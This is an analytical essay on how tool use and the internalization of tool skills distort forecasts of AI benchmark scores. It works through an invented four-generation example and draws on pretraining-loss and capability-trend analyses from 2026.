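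Two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 were 54% and 87%. The lower one came from 17 models that all had the same simple tools: a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The higher one also used the best publicly reported scores, from agents whose tools and prompts nearly always differed. Tools and prompts affect scores a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple tools and 62.2% in the best public agent.

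Neither forecast adds a separate bonus for tools. The lower one assumes that the relation between chat rating and score will be the same for agents with these tools as it was for past models. The higher one also assumes that developers will keep improving tools and prompts at about the same rate as in the past.

Internalization could make ratings unreliable predictors of agent scores. A model that absorbs some of a tool's work may give better chat answers, which raises its rating. The curve then predicts a higher agent score, even if the agent could already do that work with its tools. The tests on past data could not reveal this problem because they used six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, none of which tested agents. Some of the tested forecasts also extended only two months ahead.

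Forecasters can also extend agent scores over time without an intermediate rating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length doubled every 7 months in METR's original estimate, but about every 3.5 months among newer models. Over two years, it would grow by a factor of about 11 at the first rate and about 116 at the second. Both projections assume that whatever mix of better models and better tools produced the past trend will continue.

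### Four invented generations

Suppose a developer releases four generations of a model and tests each with and without the same tool. Ordinary progress adds 5 points per generation to both scores. In addition, 15 points' worth of skill moves from the tool into the weights in the second generation, and 10 points' worth in the third. A forecaster sees the first two generations and predicts the next two:

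| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free score | 20 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| With-tool score | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Tool gap | 30 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Forecast of tool-free score | | | 60 | 80 |
| The same, plus the original 30-point bonus | | | 90 | 110 |
| Forecast from with-tool scores | | | 60 | 65 |

The forecast with a fixed bonus is 30 points too high for the third generation. Five of those points come from overestimating the tool-free score. The other 25 come from adding a 30-point bonus when the real gap has shrunk to 5. For the fourth generation, the same method predicts an impossible score of 110%.

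The error follows a simple rule. Let m be the number of points that moved into the weights between the first two generations. The tool-free trend projects another m points of gain in every later generation, although the with-tool score gets none of them. The old bonus then counts the first m points again. A forecast k generations ahead is therefore too high by

(k + 1) × m,

provided that the with-tool score keeps rising at its ordinary rate. With m = 15, that is 30 points for one generation ahead and 45 for two.

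An S-shaped curve removes the impossible score but leaves most of the error. In the first generation, the tool multiplies the odds of a right answer by four. If that factor stays fixed and the tool-free odds keep growing at the rate seen between the first two generations, the forecasts are 88% and 95%, but the true scores are 60% and 65%. The factor actually falls to about 1.8 by the second generation and 1.2 by the third, so the increase in compute needed to match the tool's benefit has gone from large to small.

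A forecaster who retests the second model will find a gap of 15 instead of 30, and updating the bonus to match lowers the predictions to 75 and 95. These are still too high because the tool-free trend is too steep.

Assuming a fixed bonus also causes errors in the other direction. Someone who has only the with-tool trend might subtract 30 points to estimate the third model's score without its tool. That gives 30%, but the model would score 55%. This underestimate is the more dangerous mistake for an operator who plans to contain a model by cutting off its interpreter.

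### When the with-tool trend fails too

The with-tool forecasts in the table are exactly right because the with-tool score rises by 5 points each time. If the developer gave the fourth model a better tool that raised its score from 65% to 80%, the with-tool forecast would be 15 points too low. Testing the fourth model with the old tool as well would still give 65%, which would show that the extra 15 points came from the change of tool.

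The trend can also fail when the tool stays the same. A model that no longer needs an interpreter for routine arithmetic may use it to search through cases in problems it previously could not start. Suppose this adds 10 points to the third model's with-tool score and 15 to the fourth's. The tool-free scores stay at 55% and 60%, but the with-tool scores rise to 70% and 80%, above the forecasts of 60% and 65%. The tool gap, which had fallen from 30 points to 15, remains at 15 for the third model and grows to 20 for the fourth.

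In this version, skill has moved into the weights as before, but the gap no longer shrinks after the second generation. A steady or growing gap is therefore poor evidence against internalization. The gap in GPT-5.6 Sol's BenchCAD scores widened slightly, which would fit this pattern but has other possible explanations.

### Why two series of scores can't identify the cause

In the identity that Ma and colleagues used for zoom tools, the change in the with-tool score is the sum of the changes in the tool-free score and the tool gap. Between the first two invented generations, this gives

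5 = 20 − 15.

The fixed-bonus forecast assumes that the last term will be zero. Extrapolating from the with-tool scores requires only that the total stay steady, so it can work even if both parts change a lot.

The second model's scores of 40% and 55% are compatible with at least three histories, which differ in what a control model would have scored:

| What changed in training | Control model, without the tool | Gain due to training with the tool |
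|---|---|---|
| Training with the tool supplied most of the gain | 25% | 15 points |
| The developer added many worked solutions | 40% | 0 points |
| Better pretraining supplied most of the gain | 35% | 5 points |

In the second history, the tool gap shrinks because the model has learned from the worked solutions to do problems that it used to get right only with the tool. No skill has moved from the tool into the weights, yet both published scores are the same as in the first history.

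A longer record doesn't solve the problem, because each new generation adds two known scores but also another unknown, the score its control would have reached. The two histories lead to different forecasts. In the first, the tool-free score must rise more slowly once the model has absorbed everything it can from the tool, while in the second it can keep rising as long as more worked solutions help.

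### Faster pretraining as a rival cause

The cause in the third history was better pretraining, which became a serious possibility for real models in 2026. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen. In November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argues that most other techniques make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining.

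*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.70 or slightly below. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

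Base-model loss is an unusually strict tool-free measure. The model cannot call a tool while predicting the sample, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan also says loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. If a tool-free benchmark score rises while the loss falls, better pretraining may therefore explain some of the rise without any contribution from tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's large tool-free gain over GPT-5.5 came while OpenAI's loss was falling rapidly.

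Language models can become more capable while their loss barely changes. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning, distillation and internalization could all contribute to such gains, but we can't separate their effects using the loss figures.

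The size of the 2026 break is also somewhat uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The sample of code is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

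A more important complication is that two broad indices of model capability, Epoch AI's and METR's own, show no break at that point. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model with a better base may gain less from writing more, and the two effects may partly cancel out. Faster pretraining is then a plausible cause of a steeper tool-free trend, but a forecaster can't assume that a given fall in loss will raise a benchmark score by a fixed amount.

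Loss isn't a clean control for internalization either. If OpenAI trained its base models on tool output, as Meta did with CWM, some of what they learned from tools may already have lowered their loss, especially since the test sample is code.

### Temporary gains that look like lasting trends

Internalization can steepen a trend in tool-free performance only until the model has absorbed what it can. Other changes in training may also have temporary effects, and a trend line fitted while such effects last will overshoot afterwards.

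OpenAI's falling loss may reflect a temporary period of catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The commenter presents this as the leading explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, the rate of 0.156 a year should eventually slow. A comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a similar argument about METR's task lengths. It suggests that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining in scale, and that if its contribution stopped growing, it would have permanently moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

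Combining developers in one series can create another false pattern. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments begun in 2024, separates the capability trends of OpenAI and Anthropic. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later. A forecaster who follows only the best score from any company could mistake these two changes for repeated acceleration of the whole field. A record of tool-free scores has the same problem if its leading models come from developers that adopted tool training at different times.

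Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress. Progress sped up on three, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted the data best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months, so the timing alone can't show which mattered most.

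WeirdML V2 was the measure on which progress did not speed up. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. If reinforcement learning had moved a large amount of general programming skill from tools into weights, progress on this test might have sped up. The evidence is weak, however, because the data covers only about a year before reasoning models. Epoch AI also suggests that developers had not trained models for such a restricted setting.

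### What a forecaster should record

The most basic requirement is two scores for each model, one with the tool and one without, using the same checkpoint, questions, reasoning effort and token limit. The results for each question are worth keeping along with the totals, because they show whether a newer model can now solve without the tool the questions its predecessor could solve only with it.

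Forecasters should keep the tools fixed by saving one version of the interpreter or search system, with its prompts and call limits, and running every new model with it. They can also report results with the best current tools as a second series, as Pimpale and colleagues did. The difference between the two series estimates how much newer tools and prompts add.

A forecaster also needs to know how much each model trained with the tool. Useful details include the number of traces, which model wrote them, whether training masked the observations, and whether someone rewrote the tool calls as ordinary reasoning. The forecaster should also record each base model's loss, preferably on a fixed sample that resembles the benchmark. Outsiders rarely have any of this information, so developers would have to publish it or share it with evaluators.

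The record should also include a control run. Repeating all of a leading model's training would be too expensive, but a developer could start two copies from one checkpoint and give only one of them the tool during the last stage. This comparison would miss anything the model had already absorbed from tool traces in pretraining. Using a pair of smaller models would be even cheaper, but models have varied so much in how much skill they retain that the result would be only a rough guide.

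Finally, the forecaster needs an estimate of how much the model could absorb. If 5 points of the original 30-point bonus in the invented example come from questions that need outside information, at most 25 can move into the weights. Suppose a control run also shows that 5 of the 20 points gained by the second model came from ordinary progress. The other 15 moved from the tool, so 10 remain. The next tool-free score is then

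F + p + min(m, R),

where F is the current tool-free score, p is ordinary progress, m is the number of points that moved last time, and R is the number that can still move. For the third generation this gives 40 + 5 + 10 = 55, and for the fourth 55 + 5 + 0 = 60. Both are correct, whereas extending the first two scores gave 60 and 80.

Real forecasts will be much less exact. The formula assumes that transfer continues at its last rate until nothing is left to transfer. R can also grow when a vision model gets sharper pictures or a language model gets a larger token budget, so the forecaster should re-estimate it after any such change.
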